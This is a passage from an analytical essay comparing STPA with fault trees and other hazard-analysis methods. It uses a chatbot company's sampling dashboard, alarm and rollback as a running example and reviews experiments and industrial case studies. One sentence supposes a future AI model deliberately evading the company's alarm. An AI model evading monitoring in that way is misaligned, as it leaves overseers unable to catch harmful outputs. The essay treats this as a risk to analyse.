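Suppose the chatbot goes three months without a serious incident, so managers have the dashboard sample fewer chats. It then picks up fewer dangerous answers, and managers take the low count as a reason to cut sampling again. Thomas describes the same pattern in industry, where low accident rates lead to complacency and pressure on safety budgets, which lead to higher accident rates.

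Ordinary fault trees represent this badly. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) notes that they are generally acyclic, so an analyst can't draw a loop. Their outcomes are also binary. If a sample shrinks from 5% of chats to 0.5%, an analyst must classify it as either adequate or inadequate, and the tree doesn't show that it is getting worse. Carlucci and colleagues object that fault trees assume an identifiable triggering event, and this objection is strongest here because no single cut in the sampling triggers anything.

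NASA's handbook offers a partial solution: recalculating the tree as new data arrive, including data on ageing parts and near failures. This is common in the nuclear industry. If the alarm's miss rate rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the updated probability is 1 − 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.314, so the company can see that the probability has risen, but not why. If it estimates the miss rate from the dashboard, the cuts to the dashboard may hide the change.

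A control structure is made of loops, so an STPA analyst can at least draw the cycle, but the drawing doesn't show how fast anything changes. For an early STPA of a public water system, Leveson (2003) used one kind of model for the system's fixed structure and added system dynamics models, which simulate how quantities such as budgets and workloads affect each other over time. The ability to handle gradual change therefore came partly from the simulation. From an STPA without one, the chatbot company might learn which loop to worry about, but not whether it has two months or two years to act.

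Delay is easier to represent in a fault tree. *Dynamic fault trees* add gates that depend on timing. A priority-AND gate produces its output only if its input events happen in a set order, and a simultaneous-AND gate only if they happen at the same time. With a priority-AND gate, the analysts can add a branch in which harm spreads before the rollback finishes.

To put a number on the new branch, they need to know how the times vary. Suppose harm takes one hour on average and the response six, independently of each other, and that both times follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of the event in the next minute doesn't depend on how long people have already waited. Harm then comes first with probability 6/(6 + 1), or about 0.857. The company suffers the loss if the alarm or the tool fails, or if both work and harm wins the race:

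0.118 + 0.882 × 6/7 = 0.874.

The original tree gave 0.118. Most of the risk was in the branch nobody had drawn, and more precise estimates for the other two branches would not have revealed it. Dynamic gates let an analyst include order and delay, but the tree is still acyclic, and the analyst still has to think of the race condition.

### Risk without probabilities

An STPA doesn't produce a figure like 0.874. The usual definition of risk combines probability with severity, but Leveson defines it by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints. Leveson had already announced a definition that used "vulnerability" rather than likelihood in *New STAMP-related papers* (Leveson, 2014). A company can still rank its losses by severity, but the method gives it no way to tell a scenario it should expect every month from one it should expect once a century.

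STPA gives no way to rank the scenarios it finds, which is a handicap for anyone with a limited budget. *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) applied STPA to a backup cooling system for spent fuel at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. The system is fairly simple and manually operated, yet the analysis produced a large number of scenarios. Designers may be able to deal with all of them, but the owner of a finished plant probably can't.

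Fault trees can rank failures by how much they contribute to the probability of an accident. According to NASA, often only 10% to 20% of the basic events in a tree contribute significantly to the probability of the top event. In the chatbot's original tree, a perfect rollback tool would lower that probability from 0.118 to 0.10, while a perfect alarm would lower it to 0.02, so a company that trusted that tree would spend its money on the alarm. A probability can also be checked against a numerical limit on acceptable risk, whereas an STPA can't show that a system meets such a limit. Finland's nuclear regulator requires a probabilistic risk assessment for every power reactor, so a Finnish plant could not submit an STPA instead.

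In defence, Thomas argues that probability estimates are often worthless. No data exist on how often requirements turn out to be flawed. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, people thought the plant's procedures were safe, so any estimate would probably have been wrong. Once somebody knows about a flaw, fixing it is better than guessing its probability. Human error also isn't random. Before the Texas City refinery explosion of 2005, operators bypassed the safe way of venting hydrocarbons because supervisors had encouraged the shortcut, which saved time and had worked before. An analyst who treated this as a random error would have missed both the cause and the remedy.

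Jackson's slides give a better example, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer left the software out of its fault tree, yet assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy.

Thomas goes further and argues that any probability other than 0% or 100% for a flawed requirement only shows that the engineers haven't finished their work. This argument is too strong, because a company with forty scenarios and enough engineers to work on ten has to choose among them, and even without numbers, that choice depends on somebody's guess about likelihood.

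The defence is stronger for novel AI risks, such as a future model deliberately evading the alarm, because nobody can calculate a failure rate for a kind of event that has never happened, and each new model may behave differently from the last. But a company can measure figures like 0.10 and 0.02. The chatbot's owners could plant known dangerous answers among the sampled chats and count how many the alarm misses, and they could time their rollback rehearsals.

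Even accurate probabilities can mislead if the events aren't independent. Suppose the company lets the safety team, as well as the release manager, order rollbacks. If each independently overlooks a dangerous version 10% of the time, both overlook it 1% of the time. But they read the same dashboard, and if the dashboard causes every miss, the true figure is 10%. Thomas points to the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers had believed that the primary and backup O-rings were independent, but cold and mechanical pressure affected both, and they failed together.

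Fault trees can account for shared components if the analyst knows about them. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) shows how to calculate probabilities when several fault trees in one event tree share components. The analyst fixes the state of each shared component, works out the remaining probabilities for that state, and combines the results. For the chatbot, that means one calculation with the dashboard working and one with it broken. The control structure is a good place to look for shared components because it shows when two controllers have the same source of feedback.

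### Putting STPA results into a risk assessment

That suggests using STPA to find scenarios and a probabilistic risk assessment to weigh them. In the chatbot example, an STPA analyst notices the late rollback, and someone measures how long the alarm and the rollback take and adds the third branch to the fault tree. The company can then compare remedies.

| Change | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
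| None | 0.874 |
| Alarm and rollback tool never fail | 0.857 |
| Average response falls from six hours to 30 minutes | 0.412 |
| Both improvements | 0.333 |

Using only the original tree, the company would have paid for a more reliable alarm and gained almost nothing. The STPA showed that a slow response was dangerous, but it did not show how much a faster one would help.

Real scenarios are harder to convert. The existing risk model at Loviisa has a single probability that operators fail to recognise the need for the backup system or fail to operate it. Koivisto's STPA describes more specific scenarios. In one, the operator connects the pump to a water tank that is already empty, perhaps because the instructions are wrong or the operator misunderstands the situation. This is more useful to whoever writes the instructions, but it doesn't come with a probability. The number of scenarios also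 depends on how far the analyst merges similar causes. Anyone who adds them to a fault tree has to check for overlaps first to avoid counting the same risk twice.

Koivisto describes two other attempts to combine the approaches. Bao and colleagues used a version of STPA to look for single causes that could disable several redundant digital systems at once. Berger and colleagues, working on the feedwater system at Finland's Olkiluoto plant, added a risk priority number to decide where to focus effort. Koivisto calls this ranking crude. On the Loviisa system, Koivisto judged that STPA offered little benefit for the extra time it took, although nuclear experts liked the control diagram because it combined information from many documents. Researchers have yet to settle how best to feed STPA's results into a risk model.

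### Completeness

In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) asks whether a hazard analysis has considered everything and, if so, how the analysts know. Ladkin's answer is to aim for completeness relative to a stated criterion. The analysts list every object in the system, with its properties and relations to other objects, and then look for every hazard they can express in those terms. STPA's four forms of unsafe control action provide this limited kind of guarantee, as do the minimal cut sets of a fault tree, which cover every combination of the events the analyst included. NASA's handbook warns that those events are only the ones the analyst considered realistic.

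All of these guarantees apply to a model of the system. In a message that Ladkin quotes, Rae allows that an analysis could in theory be complete within a model if somebody maintains a full and accurate causal account of the system. But Rae also argues that the more effort people put into making a model analysable, the less it resembles the real world, and the greater the chance that the danger lies outside it. In a set of slides, Jackson similarly warns that when a formal analysis finds no flaws, the system may be safe, or the analyst may have made a wrong assumption, left out an interaction or expressed the requirement badly. The interlock passed its final check because Jackson assumed that nobody reaches in immediately after opening the door, but somebody who does can still get a fatal shock.

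Thomas criticizes fault trees for starting from an unwanted event that the analyst has to find by other means. STPA has the same weakness, because it starts from losses that the stakeholders choose. The chatbot company listed one loss, serious harm from bad advice. If the chatbot also reveals one user's medical history to another, the rollback tree would not include it, and the analysts could complete all four steps of the STPA without finding it. Asking every stakeholder what they value would help, but only if the analysts count patients as stakeholders.

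## Experiments and matched teams comparing the methods

STPA prompts analysts to consider causes that they would have to think of unprompted when using a fault tree, but that doesn't prove that people who use STPA find more causes. Rae wanted evidence that a company with a better technique is more likely to build a better system, but nobody seems to have run a study that ambitious. Researchers have instead given the same system to people using different methods and compared the results.

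Such a comparison is fair only if the analysts are about equally skilled and don't know the answer in advance. Many published comparisons are demonstrations rather than tests. Thomas (2020), for example, applied STPA, HAZOP, fault trees and FMEA to a cooling system, and told the audience that the STPA results were "selected to show key differences between methods". This is a reasonable way to teach STPA.

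### Students at Stuttgart

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA. They knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had done so. The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, 16 of them on master's courses. All had some experience with embedded software, but most rated their experience of safety analysis as poor.

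Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the students at random into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once and analysed each system once.

| System | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train door (simple) | Group C | Group B | Group A |
| Anti-lock brakes (medium) | Group B | Group A | Group C |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (complex) | Group A | Group C | Group B |

This arrangement is sensible because an unusually able group would help all three methods equally, and no method was tested only on the easy system. The students heard a one-hour lecture on safety engineering. For each method, they then had two hours of training and up to two hours to analyse the system. At the end of each session, each group merged its members' findings into one list of safety requirements for the software. The students did not know what the experiment was meant to show.

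The main measure was the number of requirements a group reported, divided by the number that all three groups reported for the same system. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also sorted the requirements into types, such as those about missing inputs or wrong outputs, and calculated the share of types each group covered.

| Mean of three groups | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
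| Share of requirement types | 0.700 | 0.633 | 0.400 |
| Minutes taken | 116 | 94 | 88 |

(The paper's text gives the mean shares of types as 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, but according to its own results table those are the medians.)

After each session the students also rated how applicable, understandable and easy to use the method was. For each pair of methods, the next table gives the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two methods were equal. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted p-values below 0.05 as significant.

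| | STPA and fault trees | STPA and FMEA | FMEA and fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.044 |
| Time | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.292 |
| Applicability | 0.185 | 0.003 | 0.090 |
| Understandability | 0.347 | 0.176 | 0.675 |
| Ease of use | 0.137 | 0.064 | 0.707 |

STPA was therefore significantly more effective than both older methods, and significantly slower. The abstract reports no significant difference in applicability, but the students rated STPA as more applicable than FMEA (p = 0.003). The paper's conclusion mentions this difference, then states in the next paragraph that there was none.

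With fifteen comparisons, one or two could look significant by chance. A strict correction divides the 0.05 threshold by fifteen, which gives about 0.0033. STPA's lead over fault trees is still significant at that threshold, but its lead over FMEA isn't.

### What the students' lists can show

These averages come from only nine group reports, three for each method, so a reader can work out the individual results from the mean, median and standard deviation. The STPA groups wrote about 40%, 45% and 47% of the requirements for their systems. The best FMEA result was 36%, and the best fault tree result was 30%. STPA therefore came first on all three systems, which would happen about once in 27 tries if the methods were equally good. This is decent evidence that the students wrote more requirements with STPA.

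It's less clear that they found more dangers. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner probably counted duplicate requirements separately, because the three mean shares, 0.443, 0.326 and 0.231, add up to exactly 1. If the fault tree group and the STPA group both wrote that the doors must stay shut while the train is moving, and the total included that requirement only once, both groups would get credit for it and the shares would add up to more than 1. The shares could also add up to 1 if no two groups ever wrote the same requirement, but that is hard to believe for something as simple as a train door.

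If duplicates were counted separately, 0.443 means only that the STPA groups wrote 44% of the entries, not that STPA missed more than half of the requirements. The experiment then can't test Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds everything the traditional methods find and more, because its figures don't show how much the lists overlapped. If the lists didn't overlap at all, the claim is false, at least for beginners, because the STPA groups missed everything the other groups found.

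Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also had no list of known hazards to check the reports against. A group could raise its score by splitting one requirement into two, or by adding requirements that would prevent nothing. This measure favors STPA, because STPA analysts can turn each unsafe control action into a constraint by inverting it, while fault tree analysts have to do more work to turn combinations of causes into requirements.

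Counting types guards better against padding, but the ten types came partly from a NASA guidebook and partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws. One type is "missing feedback", which analysts using STPA specifically look for. On average, the STPA groups covered seven types, the FMEA groups just over six and the fault tree groups four. Even with this advantage, STPA only narrowly beat FMEA, but its lead over fault trees is much harder to attribute to the choice of types.

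STPA led partly because its groups worked longer. The reported times imply that one STPA group used all 120 minutes, while the slowest fault tree group stopped after 98. The fault tree groups presumably thought they had finished, which fits the earlier complaint that fault trees have no rule for when to stop. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA is the least efficient method, but they define efficiency as time taken, regardless of what the group produced. Dividing the mean share of requirements by the mean time puts STPA first, at about 23% per hour, compared with 21% for FMEA and 16% for fault trees.

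The experiment did not test the methods on organisations or society, because the three systems consisted of a program, some sensors and a machine, with at most an operator. It also does not show how experienced engineers would do. Three of the students had studied fault trees before and two had studied FMEA, but none reported any background in STPA, so prior knowledge slightly favoured the older methods. There was also a possible bias towards STPA, because one of the three people who piloted the experiment was developing STPA software in the same research group.

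### Expert teams at a fertiliser plant

Leveson makes a related complaint that, in published comparisons with HAZOP, the HAZOP teams are usually experts, the STPA teams are often beginners who do the analysis badly, and the systems are often very simple. This is a fair objection, but it also means that a company without trained STPA analysts should expect worse results than experts get.

The study that Leveson considers the most scientific avoids this problem. *Comparative Analysis of Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP) and Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Jamal et al., 2022) compared expert teams on a real fertiliser plant. According to Leveson, each team included people with more than ten years' experience of its method. Both teams analysed the plant's carbon dioxide removal system, which has automatic and human controls.

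The HAZOP team worked before the plant opened. Its facilitators had decades of experience, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The team produced 436 actions, most of them about interlocks, alarms, procedures and conditions such as "no flow". But it did not identify the requirement that a valve cut off the seal gas supply when the methanator, a reactor that turns leftover carbon oxides into methane, shut down automatically. This missing requirement contributed to a hydrogen fire after the plant opened.

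The STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, its causes or the repairs. It had less than half as many members as the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the plant less well. Its members could ask questions that arose from the analysis, but the answers could use only material from before the plant opened.

Both teams found ordinary physical problems, such as a blocked valve. Leveson reports that the HAZOP team did not adequately consider missing or unsafe logic in the automation, missing feedback, operators' wrong assumptions about the automation, or conflicts between controllers. For example, an automatic shutdown downstream could coincide with an operator's command to open a valve. Only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrective actions that followed it.

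STPA could lead an analyst to the missing requirement. "Close the seal gas valve" is a command, and in step 3 the analyst has to ask when not giving it would be hazardous. One possible answer is "when the methanator has tripped." A HAZOP team could reach the same answer by considering "more flow" in the seal gas line, but only if somebody also thought about what the methanator was doing at the time.

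This is the best evidence that STPA can find a real danger that capable people missed with another method. It is much weaker evidence about how often that happens. The STPA team began after a fire that the HAZOP had not foreseen, so the comparison could only show that STPA found the missing requirement or that both methods missed it. When a HAZOP prevents a fire that an STPA would have missed, there is no fire to investigate, so nobody chooses that plant for a comparison.

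A new group of experts might have noticed the valve with either method, much as Sanders found new features in the interlock that Jackson had already analysed. To separate the effect of the method from that of a fresh look, Jamal and colleagues would have needed a second HAZOP team that also knew nothing about the fire.

Leveson reports the 436 HAZOP actions but not how many actions STPA produced or how many of the 436 the STPA team also found. These details matter because the people reporting the success have an interest in it. Leveson developed STPA with John Thomas, one of Jamal's co-authors. The result may still be right, but a repetition by people with no stake in either method would be very valuable.

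The result also can't settle whether STPA beats tree-based methods, because Jamal and colleagues didn't test them. A fault tree might have led to the valve quickly, since an analyst who put "hydrogen fire" at the top would have to ask where the hydrogen could come from and what should have cut it off. But it may also have done even worse than HAZOP, which looks for deviations as well as failures.

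STPA took less time than HAZOP in the team comparison, but it took the longest of the methods in the Stuttgart experiment. The results may differ because the Stuttgart students were new to STPA, or because HAZOP is slower than the methods STPA was compared with there. Leveson writes that STPA has cost less than other standard techniques in other industries, particularly once people have experience with it, but accepts that researchers still need to compare its cost with HAZOP's.

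### Counting false alarms

If a method produces a long list of dangers, many of them may not be real. Neither the Stuttgart experiment nor Leveson's account of the fertiliser study measures this. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and each other, have tried to measure it using signal detection theory. They compare an analyst's list with a benchmark and count the hits, the misses, the false alarms and the risks that the analyst correctly left out.

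Suppose there are 100 possible risks, of which the benchmark treats 20 as real.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 20 | 16 | 11 |
| False alarms, out of 80 | 14 | 1 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four counts into one number. It is 1 for perfect agreement with the benchmark and about 0 for guessing:

(hits × correct omissions − false alarms × misses) ÷ √[(hits + false alarms)(hits + misses)(correct omissions + false alarms)(correct omissions + misses)].

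Analyst A finds more of the real risks, but analyst B scores higher because almost everything on B's list is real. A safety engineer might still prefer A, since missing a real danger is usually worse than checking a false one. The score also depends on how complete the benchmark is, because a real danger that an analyst finds but the benchmark's creators overlooked counts as a false alarm.

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, used this approach to compare STPA with two other systems-based methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS, both of which represent work as networks. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate agreement with the benchmark. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant, so the study did not show that STPA was more accurate.

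STPA did better in a smaller study, *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023). Four analysts assessed the same imaginary workplace, each using a different method: STPA, EAST-BL, Net-HARMS or FRAM. The STPA analyst had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest rate of false alarms and the highest Matthews correlation coefficient. But with only one analyst per method, STPA's better results may be due to the analyst's skill rather than the method.

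These studies are useful partly because the researchers don't belong to Leveson's group. Most of them work at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia. Their results suggest that STPA is at least as good as other systems-based methods, but they didn't compare it with fault trees, event trees or bow-ties. Many of the same researchers have also tested CAST, the method for investigating accidents. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared it with AcciMap and AcciNet in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* and found no meaningful difference in how consistent people's results were when they repeated an analysis.

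### No controlled test on AI

There seems to be no published experiment in which comparable teams applied STPA and an older method to the same AI system. The closest studies compare STPA with its own extensions.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) presents DeepSTPA, a version of STPA for systems that contain machine learning. Its control structure includes the development of the model and the finer workings of the machine learning component. Its developers compared it with ordinary STPA and found more hazards, causes and remedies with DeepSTPA, but it was more complicated and took longer. They call the result unsurprising, because an analyst who models more control actions will find more unsafe ones. Any comparison with STPA calls for caution for this reason, since a team can lengthen its list of findings just by drawing a more detailed diagram.

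*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) extends STPA to software that changes its own behaviour as it runs. It argues that the extended method should be at least as effective as the original because it keeps every original step. That would follow if analysts had unlimited time, but the added steps can take time away from the original ones. The paper proposes an experiment comparing a control group that uses ordinary STPA with a group that uses the extension. The researchers would compare the number of unsafe control actions and loss scenarios each group finds, the complexity of its control structures and the effort involved. Like the Stuttgart experiment, this one would count findings without checking whether they were right.

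The same paper mentions that it would be better to compare the causes analysts identified with the hazards people reported over the system's lifetime. An AI company could do this without waiting for a disaster. Before it launched the chatbot from the earlier example, one team could draw fault trees and another could carry out an STPA, with equal time and the same documents. Someone else would keep both reports sealed for a year and then check them against every incident, including minor ones. Unlike the fertiliser study, this comparison could favour either method, because nobody would choose the system for what one of them had missed.

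Testing one chatbot wouldn't be enough, but the comparison wouldn't need many products. If the methods were equally good and ties were impossible, STPA would win on all five of five products only once in 32 tries. Four wins would be weak evidence that STPA is better, because it would win on at least four by chance about 19% of the time.

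## Industrial case studies outside AI

Engineers have applied STPA to many real aircraft, cars and computer services, often after someone else analysed the same system with an older method. These systems are more realistic than the ones in the Stuttgart experiment, and most of the analysts are professionals. However, as at the fertiliser plant, usually no fresh team repeated the older method for comparison.

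### FMEA and a car's automatic brakes

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a forward collision avoidance system, which warns a driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Sulaman, a doctoral student at Lund University, had already done an STPA of the system. Beer, a consultant with 20 years' experience in industry, then did an FMEA from the same documents without looking at Sulaman's results.

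The STPA produced 22 hazards and the FMEA 21. Most of these were missing or wrong signals, which Leveson and Thomas would class as unsafe control actions or causes. According to the paper, the lists shared 13 hazards, while STPA alone found 9 and FMEA alone found 8. The 9 should be 11, because two broad STPA entries each cover two FMEA entries, so the 13 shared FMEA entries match only 11 of the 22 STPA entries.

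Three of the hazards found only with STPA involve the car braking unnecessarily. An STPA analyst is likely to notice this because step 3 involves considering when giving a command would be dangerous. FMEA can also cover unnecessary braking, and Sulaman and colleagues use false activation of the brakes as an example of a failure mode when they explain the method, but Beer's worksheet has no row for it. The hazards found only with FMEA include a failure to hand braking back to the driver, a slow operating system and an attacker who impersonates one of the car's sensors.

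Some of the matching is doubtful. Beer listed a warning display that fails, and Sulaman listed a missing warning, but the paper counts the missing warning as something FMEA didn't find. Both analysts listed faulty radar and cameras, but the paper counts this as two hazards, one found only by STPA and the other only by FMEA. The two lists were therefore more alike than the totals suggest.

Even so, the study is a counterexample to Leveson and Thomas's claim that, in every comparison, STPA has found everything the older methods found. Sulaman's STPA includes delayed signals, which may cover the slow operating system, but it doesn't cover the attacker. A defender of STPA could reply that Sulaman used an early version of the method, and that the handbook now tells analysts who care about security to consider adversaries. That would explain the gap, but it would also mean that STPA's findings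 depend on which questions the analyst remembers to ask.

Two people using the same method could easily have produced similar totals. Suppose a system has 36 hazards, and two analysts each have an independent 60% chance of noticing any given one. On average, each analyst lists about 22 hazards. Both find about 13 of the same hazards (36 × 0.6 × 0.6), and each finds about 9 that the other missed. These figures are very close to the ones in the paper's text, even though both analysts in this example use the same method. To show that STPA made the difference, Sulaman and colleagues would have needed a second FMEA analyst and ideally a second STPA analyst.

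The paper gives better evidence that the two methods provide different kinds of detail. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors. FMEA gave each problem a risk priority number, the product of scores from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. The failure to hand back braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, while the attack scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15. Sulaman and colleagues warn that such numbers can mislead. The attack scored low mainly because Beer judged it very unlikely, and a team that worked down the list from the top might never reach it.

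### Functional hazard assessment

Aircraft engineers often begin with functional hazard assessment (FHA). They list what the aircraft has to do, consider how each function could fail, and classify the failures by severity. Like FMEA and HAZOP, FHA usually produces a table. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is the better choice for systems of several interacting, software-heavy parts.

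*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports figures from a 2017 study by MIT and the US Air Force. Separate expert teams applied STPA and FHA to a drone with software that detects and avoids other aircraft. The study divided unsafe coordination between controllers into nine categories. FHA didn't cover five of them at all, and those five contained about 45% of the known hazardous scenarios. In the other four, FHA missed 55% of the scenarios that STPA had found. These figures imply that FHA found about a quarter of the scenarios (0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.25).

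That is a large gap, but the study's design favoured STPA. The study was meant to extend STPA to coordination problems, and its figures mostly measure FHA against what STPA had found. They don't show how many dangers the FHA team found that the STPA team missed, or how the methods compared beyond coordination.

In 2022, engineers at the helicopter maker Bell reported that they had planned to add their STPA results to their existing safety assessments, but found that FHA had no way to represent some of the unsafe behaviour, even after they knew about it. A more careful FHA team would have had the same difficulty, which makes this finding more informative than another count of missed hazards.

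Both examples come from an appendix in which Thomas and Van Houdt summarise about 60 uses of STPA in aviation, which they call a selection from thousands. The appendix contains no case in which an older method found a danger that STPA missed. After the result on car brakes, it would be surprising if this had never happened in aviation, so such cases were probably either not published or not selected. The appendix is useful for finding examples, but it can't show how often STPA does better than older methods.

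### Fault trees and the aircraft guidance

Fewer case studies compare STPA with fault trees. One concerns the H-II Transfer Vehicle, an unmanned Japanese spacecraft that carried supplies to the International Space Station. Its developers had used fault trees to get it certified, taking NASA's safety requirements into account. Sulaman and colleagues report that Ishimatsu and others later carried out an STPA and concluded that it found every cause in the fault tree analysis, plus further causes involving software, system design and the integration of parts.

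They went too far in concluding that fault tree analysis could not have identified some of these additional causes, because fault trees can include such causes. The missing branches show only that the original analysts left them out. Still, the analysts were professionals working on a real spacecraft with a strong reason to be thorough, so their omissions are more worrying than those of students.

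Fleming and others made a similar comparison for a new air traffic procedure that lets aircraft over the ocean change altitude when the usual separation rules would prevent it. The traditional analysis already existed as an official document. STPA produced 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official documents. Leveson and Thomas co-wrote both this study and the spacecraft study. One reason Sulaman and colleagues give for doing their own comparison is that many of the earlier ones involved STPA's developers.

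Fleming and colleagues applied STPA to the example in the aerospace guidance ARP 4761, an aircraft wheel brake system, and found hazards missing from the guidance's analysis. Many of these involved software, human factors and operations. The guidance includes both FHA and fault trees, so the comparison doesn't show which method missed the hazards. Ladkin considered redoing a worked example a standard way to compare methods, but was wary of generalizing from it.

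Thomas and Van Houdt also give a fuller account of the cooling system that Thomas used in his 2020 talk. Separate teams of professionals applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA without knowing about the accidents the real system had after entering service. Only the STPA team found the flaws behind those accidents, including unsafe automation and wrong assumptions about the operators. The test was fairer than the selected results in the talk suggest, and it included fault trees, which the fertiliser plant study did not. But it has the same bias as that study in the choice of system.

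### Engines that shut down in flight

The best evidence that STPA finds real hazards that other methods miss comes from Rolls-Royce. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, engineers applied STPA to an airliner's engine control system after it had passed the usual safety assessment and independent reviews and had flown for two years. They found a common-mode failure, a single problem that could defeat several safeguards at once, with potentially catastrophic results. They also found 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, and the company had to make several late design changes.

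Other aircraft had control systems meant to do the same job but developed and approved without STPA. The software in one of these systems unexpectedly shut down both engines during operation. Nobody died, and no one took preventive measures until a second double shutdown, after which the people responsible issued a safety bulletin and changed the software, requirements and pilots' procedures. Thomas and Van Houdt write that both events happened exactly as the STPA had predicted years earlier, and that the changes matched its recommendations.

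This is stronger evidence than most case studies because the analysis came before the shutdowns, so hindsight could not have shaped it. However, the shutdowns happened in systems other than the one analysed, and readers have to trust Thomas and Van Houdt's judgement that the systems were equivalent. The events also confirm only some of the causes on the list. The rest may be just as serious, or they may never lead to an accident.

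The engineers also may not have needed STPA to find the common-mode failure. Fault tree analysts look for common causes too, and a new team might have found this one by drawing a new tree after two years of flight tests. Nobody tried this, so the case shows that a second analysis was worth doing, but not that it had to use STPA.

### What aviation regulators concluded

The list of uses is an appendix to an evaluation that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored and published in July 2024. About 20 FAA experts took part, along with experts from the European and Brazilian aviation regulators, the UN's aviation agency and NASA. More than 80% of the participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

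The participants first drew up questions that an evaluation of STPA should answer. Then they learned the method in workshops and applied it, individually and in groups, to real systems that other teams had already assessed in the standard way. Afterwards they compared their results with the standard assessments and with flaws found when the systems were in use. Neither the participants nor the earlier teams had known about those flaws during their analyses. Finally, the participants answered the questions in a survey.

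According to the report, the participants found flaws in design, requirements, human interactions and operations that the earlier teams had overlooked. All of them said that STPA offered a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about people and automation. On each question, more than two-thirds of those who responded chose the answer favourable to STPA. Most believed that STPA would have been more reliable than current methods at catching the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Some who answered that question had missed part of the discussion of the accidents. The participants recommended pilot projects, training and official guidance, and some wanted regulators to require STPA.

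The evaluation was not independent, because its lead author, John Thomas, is one of STPA's developers and the other author, Van Houdt, was one of the project's two sponsors. The findings may still be right, and experienced regulators are well placed to see what existing assessments leave out. But the report gives no count of the flaws they found or missed, and it doesn't describe a second team reassessing the same systems with the standard methods. The survey shows that people who know the current process well came to like STPA after learning it.

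Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge that the participants were those who had time for the project, that they worked on limited examples rather than a full certification, and that they didn't speak for their agencies. They also describe earlier classes for about 70 FAA staff, whose reactions were mostly favourable, though one wrote that they were "not sure how an oversight org would use" STPA directly. The FAA had no specific criteria for judging an STPA that a manufacturer submitted, so even a regulator who liked the method could have trouble telling whether an analysis was done well.

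### Google's outages

Google uses STPA mainly to prevent outages. Its results should particularly interest AI companies, which also run large software services and change them often. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) summarises a Google pilot that Falzone and Thomas described in 2021. Two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects and judged that doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

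If "part-time" meant half-time, the pilot took about five months of one person's work. That could be worthwhile, since a major outage at Google can affect a huge number of people. But the claim is a judgement about what would have happened. For it to hold, the engineers would have had to find the defects before the incidents, persuade colleagues to fix them and get the fixes right. The pilot also had no comparison group, such as two other engineers who spent the same five months looking for defects with fault trees or code review.

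*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes the company's wider move towards STAMP. SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping services running. Google already used reliability targets, gradual releases and detailed reviews after incidents, and failures had become rarer even as its services grew. Because the company was adding STPA to methods that already worked fairly well, its experience provides little evidence about whether STPA works better than a good fault tree.

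An outage described in Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* shows the kind of problem STPA can reveal in software. One program received bad information from another and scheduled an unsafe action for 30 days later. Indicators showed that the action was coming, but no engineer was watching them, and the action went ahead and caused the outage. The problem was in the feedback, as it was with the chatbot company's dashboard. Holthaus writes that software developers usually design commands carefully but spend much less time, if any, on feedback.

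An STPA control structure distinguishes commands from feedback, while the dataflow diagrams engineers often draw for software show only information moving between programs. A typical control structure at Google has only 10 to 15 boxes. In one analysis, the team drew four boxes and immediately saw that one controller lacked information it needed for its decisions. Finding this took only the first two steps of STPA, so a company might get some of the benefit without completing the analysis.

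Google's later material is mostly about teaching and adapting the method. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, two of the company's engineers discuss how it is changing STPA to make it more practical for commercial software. Conference slides published by USENIX (2025) give the example of a closed road that Google Maps doesn't mark as closed, and recommend anticipating such incidents while designing the software. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, March 2026) teaches engineers to draw control structures from a guide for on-call staff.

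### Time and training

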